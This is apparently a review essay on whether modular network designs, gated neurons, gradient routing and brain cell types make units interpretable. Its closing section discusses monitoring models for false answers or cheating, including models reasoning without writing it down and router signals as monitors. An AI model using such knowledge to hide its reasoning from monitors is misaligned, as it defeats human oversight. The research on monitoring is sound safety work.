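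SoLU's designers worried that the model was using normalization to keep its other features in superposition, in activations too small to notice. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text after normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the performance results. SoLU may have made some features easier to find and others harder to find.

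Elhage and colleagues also later lost confidence in the ratings, and now consider them a poor guide for choosing architectures. Raters saw only strong activations, and further experiments suggested that a neuron can appear to respond to one thing when it is strongly active but respond to several at lower activations. This problem is worse for gated neurons, because their activations are mostly weak when the gate is closed.

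### Comparing gated and ungated models

The SoLU study used blinded raters to compare models of the same size that predicted text equally well. Research on gates lacks a similar comparison of models with and without them, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide one.

The evidence is indirect. Qwen3-32B, where Cammarata found mostly legible neurons, is a gated model, so gates don't prevent people from describing neurons' strong activations. But older models without gates differ from it in many other ways, so we can't attribute its better results to the gate.

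Oh and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They trained a GELU model and a gated model, SwiGLU, with about 124 million weights each and three training runs per design. They then shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of a layer to test whether it matters which input pattern goes with which output vector. In both designs, the trained pairing was far more orderly than any shuffled one, but the difference was only about a third as large in the gated model. This suggests that a gated neuron's input pattern is a weaker clue to its output vector. However, the test measures how the vectors line up, and a person might still find either model's neurons easier to describe.

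## Do modules keep the roles their designers give them?

Researchers usually have to look for the role of an expert or a neuron after training. Designs like Monet and MoE-X encourage specialization, but training still determines what each unit specializes in. A designer can instead choose the roles first and build the network around them. If each part keeps its role, its name describes what it does, and researchers don't have to infer a label from examples.

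### Modules called "find" and "filter"

Neural module networks apply this idea very literally. They turn each sentence into a small program and run it by connecting modules, which are small neural networks with names. To check whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture, the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should locate every dog, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. The count module should count both groups, and the equal module should compare the two counts. If the answer is wrong, a person could in principle check each step to see which one failed.

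However, training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing forces a module named "find" to locate things. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names suggest. They used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are each true or false of a pair of images, and supplied the correct program for each sentence. An object detector proposed boxes around parts of the images, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging in its output. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should have chosen, and the researchers compared these with the modules' outputs. The best possible F1 was 0.89, because the detector missed some objects.

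| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1 of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden from each module | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

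The most accurate version had by far the least faithful modules. Its counter received the image features as well as the output of find, so it could do much of the task without relying on find. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still produced the correct answer, three.

A counter that only adds up probabilities can't do this. If the find module gives three boxes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the count is 1.8. If the right answer is 2, training can reduce the error only by changing the find module's output. But this counter would also count twenty boxes at 0.05 each as one object. The third version handles such cases with fewer than 300 weights and still has no access to the image.

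A module can also take over another module's job when its input carries information about the rest of the sentence. In a transformer, the vector for "car" in "red car" carries information about "red", so the "find" module might locate only the red cars, leaving nothing for the "filter" module to remove. One network failed to detect any llamas in a picture of llamas, apparently because it was searching only for llamas that were eating. Keeping information about the other words out of the module's input fixed this.

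These repairs helped a lot, but 0.47 is only about half the maximum score. The modules were also much less reliable for rare objects. The F1 for finding dogs was 0.71, compared with 0.05 for safety pins. A person who trusted the name "find" would therefore be misled most often in unusual cases, where an explanation is most useful.

Subramanian and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that answers questions about text. Adding a module that could extract an answer directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful. Training some modules on automatically generated labels for their outputs made the modules more faithful and slightly raised the answer score. The labels also helped with new kinds of question. When the network was trained to find maximums but not minimums, it scored 78.3 with the labels and 32.3 without them on questions about minimums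 and similar comparisons. In the image task, though, more faithful networks didn't generalize better.

### When separate parts do separate jobs

It is hard to say how a network should have divided the work of processing photographs, because they don't come with a list of the correct sub-tasks. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem by generating data from known rules. Each example contains numbers and a signal indicating which rule to apply. For instance, the numbers 1 and 2 give 3 if the signal means "add" and 2 if it means "multiply". A network with one module per rule could divide the work perfectly.

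They trained about 20,000 models of four kinds, on tasks with 2 to 32 rules:

- one large network without modules
- modules whose contributions depend on the whole input
- modules whose contributions depend only on the rule signal
- modules that the researchers permanently assigned to one rule each

The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks only slightly outperformed the large network, because training didn't find the best way to divide the work among modules. Letting the ordinary modular networks choose modules from the rule signal alone helped, but they still performed well below the networks with assigned modules.

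Suppose there are four equally common rules. A network might use module 1 for rule 1, module 2 for rule 2 and module 4 for both remaining rules, so that module 3 is never active. One of the measures of such collapse is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least-used module)

where R is the number of rules. Here it is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible value. Yet the modules are still fairly specialized, since knowing which module is active gives 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule. In the experiments, collapse and poor specialization both got worse as the number of rules grew.

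These results are more damaging than a failure on photographs would be, because a perfect division existed and would have improved performance. Load balancing might have reduced the collapse, but Mittal and colleagues didn't use it. In the example, load balancing would bring module 3 into use, but it wouldn't ensure that module 3 took over a whole rule.

Modules may also fail to specialize because they share too much information. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied two modules of 25 neurons, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore identify its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

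The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The modularity measure Q is 0 when every connection between the two modules is present and approaches 0.5 when almost none are. With 10% of these connections, Q is 0.41, which researchers would normally consider very modular. But each module still has about 62 connections to the other, far more than it needs to send one bit.

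To measure specialization, they tested how well each digit could be read from each module, how much removing a module hurt performance, and how a module's activity changed when only one digit changed. All three measures showed weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, two of three similar measures didn't start to rise until fewer than 1% of the connections were present.

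Separate inputs made specialization easier. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules specialized when each was too small to recognize both. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since a module that recognized one digit could often infer the other.

A module's role could even change while the network was running, so a single label for each module would be incomplete. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. Once the other digit appeared, each module specialized in its own digit, and then this difference faded as the modules exchanged information.

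These networks are tiny and have only two modules, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to language models. But the experts in a language model all share a very wide channel, the residual stream. If the same principle holds there, giving experts separate weights isn't enough to give them separate roles. Narrowing the channel would also lower accuracy, which rose with the number of connections even in the digit task.

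Changing the training may work better than cutting connections. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights to cluster into modules lowers accuracy without giving the modules meaningful roles. The paper's alternative is to reward the network for using few modules on each input and different modules on different inputs. The modules' activity then tracks the class of the input, with almost no loss of accuracy. The developers still don't choose which module gets which class.

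### Sending the updates to chosen parts

Gradient routing lets developers choose which part of a network learns from which examples. During ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how every weight should change to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes, depending on the example. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, A and B. The outputs are 3 and 4, but the right answer is 10. Ordinary training would raise both outputs. If the example is labeled "biology" and A is the part for biology, gradient routing changes only A. Over many examples, A should store what the network learns from biology texts.

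The simplest test used a network trained to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. Training routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16. A separate decoder that saw only the second 16 numbers could redraw 5–9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a good test because it checks for information that should be absent. It is also hard to pass, because a network trained on only one group of digits can normally redraw the other group too.

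A module's role can become broader than its label. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, so the label "California" would be too narrow a description of what the entry represents.

This spreading, which they call absorption, is useful for removing knowledge because developers can't label every relevant text. Once the chosen part helps to predict one virology text, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so training pushes other parts less to learn the same thing. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69 and on general text by 1.94, so the neurons were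 also used for other text. After brief retraining on general text and two virology examples, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on virology texts.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tackled the problem of neurons with other jobs. Their method treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Text | Designated part | Rest of the network |
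|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | learns | active, but doesn't learn |
| Labelled as other subjects | switched off | learns |
| No label | learns | learns |

Deleting the designated part after training should do little harm, because the rest of the network has been trained to work without it. Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and, in each layer, reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. At any given level of general performance, deleting this part left the model worse at biology than removing biology articles from the training data did. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

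The model also needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge to its original level, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. This suggests that most of the biology knowledge was in the designated part.

In a second experiment, they trained models on English and Spanish stories and designated part of each one for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the rest of the network learned only as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

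Two projects from 2026 develop this idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* adds small modules to each feed-forward layer. Labels on the training data, rather than a router, determine which module learns, and developers can then switch modules on or off for different users. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* instead tries to move the hazardous knowledge in an existing MoE model into a few chosen experts. Hazardous text updates only those experts and the routers. On general text, those experts are unavailable, so the other experts have to work without them, and any hazardous knowledge already in the other experts should gradually decay.

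All these methods let a person locate some knowledge, which is enough to delete it. They don't show how knowledge of biology is divided among the 64 biology neurons in a layer, or how the model uses those neurons to reach an answer.

### Experts named after brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) assigned a role to every expert in a language model. They copied each layer of an existing model four times and named the copies "language", "logic", "social" and "world", after networks in the human brain. A router sends each token to one copy. Unlike the experts in a standard MoE model, each copy includes the attention part as well as the feed-forward part.

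Training had three stages. The first used 3,055 worked examples in which another model had assigned every sentence to one of the four roles, and each expert learned from the sentences assigned to its role. The second stage froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. The third trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without role labels. The experts largely kept their roles through this last stage, so a small amount of supervision at the start had a lasting effect.

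They tested the roles by removing experts. Removing the logic expert substantially lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. These results fit the experts' names, but, as with the Standing Committee, some of the harm may come from removing a busy expert, since the router sends most mathematical tokens to the logic expert. Removing the language expert hurt every benchmark, so its name is a poor guide to which tasks depend on it.

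Two other checks didn't use the training labels. In the first, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. In the second, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The test for demanding reasoning picked out the logic expert, as intended. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones, and the test for social reasoning worked less well, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples.

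The names are therefore useful, though they fit some layers better than others. The largest model had three billion weights before copying. A version with standard MoE layers specialized less clearly at some sizes.

### Units with a fixed formula

A unit built to compute a sine will always do so, whereas a logic expert can end up doing other work. Equation learners, which Martius and Lampert introduced in *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016), use such fixed units to produce networks that people can read as formulas. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) describes how each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them to different kinds of unit. Some units leave their input unchanged, some take its sine or cosine, and some multiply two inputs. Training also pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

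Suppose we want to predict the acceleration of a pendulum from its angle θ, in radians, and its speed of rotation ω. After training, a network with one layer might look like this:

| Unit | Input | Output | Weight in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | ω | ω | −0.5 |
| Sine | θ | sin θ | −9.8 |
| Cosine | θ | cos θ | 0 |
| Product | θ and ω | θω | 0 |

Its answer is the weighted sum of the outputs:

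acceleration = −9.8 sin θ − 0.5ω

This is the law for a pendulum one metre long with some friction. For θ = 0.5 and ω = 2, it gives about −5.7. The formula also works outside the training range. At θ = 3 and ω = 0, it gives the correct answer, about −1.4. A ReLU network trained on angles between −1 and 1 could fit the curve in that range with short straight pieces. But if it continued in a straight line from the edge, it would predict about −19 at θ = 3.

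The method works well on small physical laws because Martius and Lampert chose the units to match them. Physical equations often combine sums, products and sines, and a short equation needs only a few units. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes a case where the network found the correct equation and extrapolated perfectly. Equation learners can also help when nobody knows the formula. *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) used one to estimate the number of ways to divide certain geometric shapes into simple pieces. The equation learner extrapolated much better than an ordinary network, whose estimates for one group of more complex shapes were typically too low by a factor of about 2.7.

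Choosing suitable units doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the right formula. If all the training angles are small, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the network could use the identity unit instead of the sine unit, fit the data just as well, and fail for large swings. The original design also leaves out square roots and logarithms, which are undefined for negative inputs, so it can only approximate laws that need them.

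The advantage shrinks as the network grows. Every neural network is already a formula, and this one is readable only because it is short. In a network with three layers of ten units each and no zero weights, the full formula for one output would contain first-layer units at least 1,000 times, nested inside sines and products. Each unit would still compute the function it is named for, but a person could not understand the whole expression. Removing weights helps only if the task has a short formula, and there is no reason to expect one for predicting the next word of a text.

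Designers can't make language a small problem, and narrow channels between modules reduce accuracy even on a digit task. The remaining option for large language models is to supervise the modules' roles, which has worked with surprisingly few labels. But supervision covers only the roles that someone thought to label, and the rest of the network stays as hard to interpret as before.

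## Does a neuron's cell type tell you what it does?

Brains are the largest networks built from distinct kinds of unit, and nobody designed the roles of those units. A cell type is a class of neurons that share measurable properties, such as their shape or the genes they use. If neurons of the same type also did the same job, we could explain a brain type by type, which would be far less work than explaining each cell. This approach works well in a few places, such as the early visual system of the fly. In the mammalian cortex, a neuron's type is a fair guide to how it takes part in a circuit but a much poorer guide to what it represents.

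### How biologists define a cell type

Biologists first sorted neurons by shape, and later also by electrical behaviour, connections and chemical markers. The standard method is now single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how strongly each cell expresses thousands of genes. Software groups cells with similar expression into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate type.

*Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification* (Mao and Staiger, 2024) reports that in the mouse cortex this method gives about 56 types of excitatory neuron, which make other neurons more active, and about 60 types of inhibitory neuron, which make them less active. A recent estimate for the whole mammalian brain is several thousand types.

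The number of cell types researchers find depends on what they measure and where. One study of excitatory neurons found 19 types in the mouse's primary visual cortex, another found 39 in the motor cortex, and a third found 56 in the visual cortex and a frontal area combined. When researchers required inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex to match in shape and electrical behaviour as well as gene expression, they found 28 types, about half as many as from gene expression alone. Mao and Staiger therefore leave open which clusters will turn out to be "real" types, whose neurons also share connections and a function.

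### Where type and function match

*Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology* (Shainer, Kappel and colleagues, 2025) notes that gene-expression types match function well in the retina and in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 118 anatomically distinct types of neuron, and each expresses its own combination of the proteins that switch genes on and off. Retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, fall into gene-expression clusters whose members share a shape and a function.

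*Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* reports that in the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in processing rewards, genetically distinct populations of neurons encode the cues that predict a reward and the reward itself.

Cell type is an especially good guide to function in the fly's visual system because the system is so repetitive. It has hundreds of similar columns, each handling one small part of the visual field, and many cell types appear exactly once per column. A neuron's type therefore indicates what it does, and its column indicates where in the visual field it does it.

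Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used this regularity to build a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from a connectome, a map of the synapses between neurons that researchers reconstruct from electron microscope images. The strength of each connection is

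weight = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

The sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, comes from data on the chemicals that each type releases and detects. The map gives the number of synapses but not the strength of each one. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that this strength is the same for every connection between the same two types. If it is 0.2 for a given pair of types, a connection with five synapses has a weight of 1 and one with ten has a weight of 2. They also assumed that all neurons of a type have the same resting voltage and response speed. Sharing values within cell types reduced the number of unknowns from more than a million to 734.

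They found these values by training the model to estimate motion in short videos, without using any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and compared the models' predictions with the results of 26 earlier experiments. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or to light getting darker. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to edges moving in particular directions, and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

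### What the fly model needed besides types

Lappalainen and colleagues then withheld some of the information to see which parts of it mattered.

| Information the model had | Predicts preference for brighter or darker | Predicts which neurons detect direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-level wiring, signs, synapse counts and training | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but without training | Yes | Poorly |
| Training, with wiring known only between types | Poorly | Poorly |
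| Training, cell-level wiring and signs, but no synapse counts | Yes | Yes, but not which direction each prefers |

The model needed the wiring between individual cells, not just which types connect to which, and a task to train on. The researchers could choose that task only because they already had a good idea of what this part of the brain is for.

They also tested how finely they had to divide the neurons into types. T4 and T5 neurons each come in four subtypes, one for each direction of motion. Treating each group of four as a single type did not worsen the predictions. This makes sense if a neuron's preferred direction comes from where its inputs lie in the visual field, because merging the types did not change that wiring. But when the researchers merged nearly all the neurons into one excitatory and one inhibitory type, the predictions were as poor as those of an untrained model.

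Even the full information left some ambiguity. One T4 subtype responds to upward motion in real flies, but the 50 models split into three groups, in which it preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The average training errors of the upward and downward groups were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than half a percent. The downward group also reversed the light preferences of two input types, so measuring one of those types in a real fly would be enough to rule out those models.

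In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred roles directly from the fly's wiring, without training a model. Seung predicts that six cell types detect the local orientation of what the fly sees, as part of a circuit for recognizing shapes. If experiments confirm this, it will be a good example of reading a unit's function from its connections, with cell type again used mainly to decide which neurons to treat alike.

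### One type, several functions in the zebrafish

Shainer and colleagues tested the link between type and function in the zebrafish tectum, a part of the brain that turns visual input into movement. They sequenced RNA from 45,766 cells from young larvae and found 66 types of neuron, half of them excitatory and half inhibitory.

To compare cell types with functions, the researchers measured both in the same neurons. They recorded neural activity with a microscope while live larvae viewed moving dots, moving stripes, an expanding dark disk and changes in brightness. They then stained the same brains for marker genes and aligned the two sets of images. This gave them the visual responses of 1,304 neurons, each with one of nine marker genes.

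For six of the nine markers, neurons that shared the marker responded more like one another than like other neurons. But when the researchers sorted a separate set of about 7,000 neurons into 17 groups by their visual responses, no group belonged to a single gene-expression type.

They also trained a classifier to predict a neuron's marker from its visual responses, its position in the tectum, or both. It was right 19% of the time with visual responses, 28% with position, and 30% with both, compared with about 11% for choosing at random among the nine markers. The visual responses therefore carry some information about type, but they add little to what position already gives.

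Position also helps explain why neurons of one type differ. Neurons with the same marker but different responses tended to be in different parts of the tectum. Their shapes varied with position too. For two of the markers, neurons near the front tended to connect locally, while those near the back tended to send long fibres elsewhere. Neurons at the back form later and receive input from a different part of the eye, so they have different neurons to connect with as they develop.

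Some of the nine marker genes are active in several of the 66 types, which weakens the result a little. Part of the variety among neurons with the same marker may come from mixing types. However, Shainer and colleagues also found a variety of shapes among neurons whose marker belongs to only one type. They conclude that a neuron's type can predict its function only in combination with its position.

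### Broad families and finer types in the mouse cortex

In the mouse cortex, how much a neuron's type predicts about it depends on how finely one divides the cells into types. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) used a method called Patch-seq, which measures three properties of the same neuron. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a neuron in a slice of brain, injects current and records the electrical response. Meanwhile, a dye spreads from the pipette through the neuron's branches so that the researcher can trace the cell's shape later. Finally, the researcher sucks out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA.

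Scala and colleagues assigned 1,227 neurons to 77 of the 90 known gene-expression types in the motor cortex, and reconstructed the shapes of about half of the neurons. The broad families were mostly easy to tell apart by shape and electrical behaviour. For example, neurons in the *Pvalb* family can fire very rapidly.

Within a family, the finer types blended into one another, often with no clear boundary. Types with more similar gene expression tended to have more similar electrical behaviour, with a correlation of 0.60 between the differences in each across 200 pairs of types from the same family. Some types also varied a good deal internally, and cells near the edge of a type tended to resemble the neighbouring type. Scala and colleagues therefore picture the family tree of cortical neurons as a banana tree, whose leaves are big and few, and not as an olive tree, whose leaves are tiny and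 numerous.

This matters for anyone hoping for a complete list of cell types, because clustering software will divide neurons into separate types even when they vary continuously. But Scala and colleagues studied brain slices, so their results can't show what the neurons respond to in a living animal.

In *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022) measured activity in the visual cortex of living mice while the mice ran or rested. They then sliced the brains and identified the recorded neurons from the expression of 72 genes. They sorted the resulting 1,090 inhibitory neurons, from four mice, into 5 subclasses, 11 types and 35 subtypes.

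Responses to images differed significantly between the five subclasses, but knowing a neuron's exact subtype gave no detectable further information about what it responded to. Moving stripes almost always suppressed neurons in one subclass, *Sncg*, but made most neurons in the other subclasses more active.

The link between activity and brain state, by contrast, differed between groups of neurons at all three levels, down to the subtypes. Some neurons were most active when the mouse was running, and others when it was still and the activity of its cortex rose and fell in slow waves. Within the *Pvalb* subclass, for instance, one type was more active during running and the other during rest.

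Bugeon and colleagues found that a single number predicted much of this variety. Without using the activity recordings, they calculated the first principal component of gene expression, which is the weighted sum of gene levels that varies most from cell to cell. A subtype's position along this component predicted its preference for running or rest, and accounted for 70% of the variation in that preference that gene expression could explain. The subclasses overlapped along the component, with one *Pvalb* type lying among the neurons of another subclass.

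Acetylcholine, a signalling chemical, could plausibly explain the link. Its levels are higher when an animal is alert, and subtypes that were more active during running had more receptors through which acetylcholine excites neurons and fewer through which it inhibits them.

The subtypes may still differ in their responses to images, even though no differences were found. But the same statistical tests on the same neurons did find differences in state, so any differences in visual responses are probably small. In these neurons, subtype is a better guide to when a cell is active than to what it represents.

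The excitatory neurons of the visual cortex partly fit this pattern. In *Correlating Anatomy and Function with Gene Expression in Individual Neurons*, Pfeffer and Beltramo (2017) first labelled neurons by their position, connections or visual responses, then sequenced their RNA. In layer 5, neurons that send fibres to the front of the brain had different gene expression from those that send them to the opposite hemisphere. In layer 2, neurons had similar gene expression even when they differed in position, connections or function. The method detected only 10–15% of the RNA molecules in a test sample, so it could have missed subtle differences, but it easily separated the well-known cell classes.

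### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neurons in many brain areas have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of variables, such as an object and the task the animal is doing. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes this as a challenge to the idea that individual neurons have clear roles.

Mixing can be useful to the neurons that receive the signals. Suppose neuron T is active, with a value of 1, only during a recall task, and neuron O is active only when the animal sees a particular object. A later neuron needs to respond when exactly one of these two things is true. It can't do so just by adding weighted inputs from T and O and comparing the sum with a threshold. If each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, the two together will pass it as well. Now add a neuron M that is active only when both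 things are true. The sum

T + O − 2M

is 1 when exactly one of them is true and 0 otherwise, so the later neuron can do its job. M has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response isn't the sum of a response to the task and a response to the object.

Neuroscientists have measured this advantage in monkeys performing two versions of a task that required them to remember two objects and their order. There were 24 possible combinations of objects and task. The responses of neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex were varied enough that a neuron receiving their signals could have sorted the 24 combinations into two groups in any of 2²⁴ ways, or about 17 million. This calculation included extra neurons simulated from 237 recorded ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable would have allowed fewer than 2⁸ ways, or 256. Responses were less varied on trials where the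 monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys were using the variety.

It is less clear how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* found some neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, and others that combined the two.

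The figures also depend on what counts as mixing. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sorts the units of a trained artificial network into four kinds of mixed selectivity. Units of the most common kind, 21.8% of units, respond to both directions of motion, which many people would call responding to one thing. Only 21.6% respond to both the rule of the task and what is on the screen.

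Mixed selectivity resembles polysemanticity in artificial networks, but superposition probably didn't cause it in the monkey experiment, where hundreds of neurons represented only three variables. A mixed neuron can still be interpretable. For example, a person could use the description "active when this object comes first in a recognition task" to predict a neuron's activity. But if each neuron has a different and irregular mixture, there may be no short description of any of them.

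### When a trained network needs distinct populations

Artificial networks are a good place to test whether a network whose neurons have mixed responses still has a use for distinct populations, because researchers can see all the connections. Ostojic and Fusi review networks that receive two signals, a and b, and a cue, called the context, that indicates which signal to report.

A small network can do this with four ReLU units, two of which the cue keeps silent in each context. Suppose a is 5 and b is 3.

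| Unit | Active in context | Computes | Value | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "report a" | a + b | 8 | ½ | 4 |
| 2 | "report a" | a − b | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| 3 | "report b" | a + b | 8 | ½ | 4 |
| 4 | "report b" | a − b | 2 | −½ | −1 |

In the first context the output is 4 + 1 = 5, which is a. In the second it is 4 − 1 = 3, which is b. (This works whenever a is at least as large as b; other units would have to handle the remaining cases.) Every unit responds to both signals, and units 2 and 4 respond to them in the same way. Someone who recorded only the responses to a and b would find no "a units" or "b units". But the units form two populations, which differ in how their output weights relate to their input weights.

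Ostojic and Fusi report that trained networks find solutions of this kind when their output weights start large, because training then mostly changes the output weights. When the output weights start small, training also changes the input weights, and the units visibly specialize in one signal or the other. Both networks do the task, which requires the populations in the wiring but not the specialization in the responses.

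Only some tasks need distinct populations of units. Researchers have trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, and described the units' weights statistically. They then built new networks by drawing random weights with the same statistics, either from one population or from several. Networks drawn from a single population could do the simpler tasks. At least two populations were needed to report one of two signals according to context, or to judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay were the same.

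However, the number of populations can change with the training settings. Under different settings, a network solved the context task with three populations, plus a fourth group of units that took no part in it. Units can also look specialized without being especially important to the task. In a task that required combining two signals, some units were selective for context, but switching them off did no more damage than switching off random units.

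### Which lessons apply to artificial networks

Cell types arise largely from development, so the same types recur in every healthy animal of a species. Researchers can study a type in one mouse and expect to find it in the next, so knowledge of it accumulates. Experts in a language model, however, acquire their roles in training. A second training run that starts from different random weights could give the same role to a different expert or divide it among several, so researchers may have to label the experts again for each model.

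Cell types also differ in form, whereas the experts in a layer usually don't. A closer counterpart in a transformer is the difference between the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer. If a component belongs to the attention part, we know that it carries information between tokens, but not what information. This is much like knowing that a neuron is inhibitory, or that it is active when the animal runs. In both brains and transformers, a unit's form is mainly evidence of how it takes part in the computation.

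The fly model's success doesn't transfer simply to artificial networks. The model predicted how neurons respond without recordings of them. In an artificial network, anyone with the weights can already calculate every activation exactly, but the neurons may still be hard to describe. The fly's neurons are easier to describe because a limited number of types repeat across the visual field and because people already understood the task, and neither is true of most of what a language model does.

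Finer types of neuron blend into one another, and some classes of artificial units may do the same. Gerstner and Schütze's classes of gated neurons depend on a cut-off along a continuous scale, so neurons just above and below it may behave almost identically. Bugeon and colleagues met the same problem with two subtypes of inhibitory neuron. The neurons' position on a continuous scale of gene expression predicted their activity better than their subtype did. The boundaries between experts don't have this problem, because each expert has its own weights.

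The result on hidden populations carries over most directly because it comes from artificial networks. Units that show no clusters in what they respond to may still form distinct groups in how they pass signals on. Finding these groups requires comparing each unit's input weights with its output weights. Neuroscientists can do this only where they have a detailed wiring map, but in a language model the weights are available for every unit.

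## What do distinct units offer someone monitoring a model?

Someone monitoring a model needs a signal that reliably accompanies what they are looking for, such as a false answer or an attempt to cheat, and that takes little enough computation to check on every response. They don't have to explain the model, so a unit that nobody can fully describe could still work as an alarm, much as a fever is a useful sign of infection to someone who doesn't know which infection it is.

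Most monitoring today relies on the model's answers and the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to signals from inside the model because it is concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

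### What a routing record contains

An MoE model already selects experts for every token, so recording the selections adds very little overhead. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers, which makes 128 selections per token. At six bits each, they take 96 bytes to store. Storing the residual stream at every layer would take about 65,000 bytes, nearly 700 times as much.

The record of which experts a model used also contains a lot of information about the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point to security research that treats expert use as a leak, because someone who sees only this record can learn about what the user wrote. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it means that routing logs may need as much protection as the conversations.

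However, the router computes its choices from the token's hidden state, so the routing record adds no information about the token for someone who has access to the hidden states. Its advantages are that it is small and consists of discrete units, which people can count and compare. Even the discreteness is partly misleading, because the router sometimes chooses between experts with nearly equal scores.

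### Router confidence on unusual text

One simple signal is how heavily the router weights its top expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured this by the router's highest softmax value, which they called confidence. They shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages of web text, and confidence was lower on the altered passages than on the originals.

Their explanation is that training aligns the router with the directions along which ordinary hidden states vary. For example, if an ordinary token gives four experts the scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first expert's softmax value is 0.71. If an unusual token matches the router's directions only half as well, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the highest softmax value falls to 0.48. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed that hidden states from reversed text are less aligned with the router.

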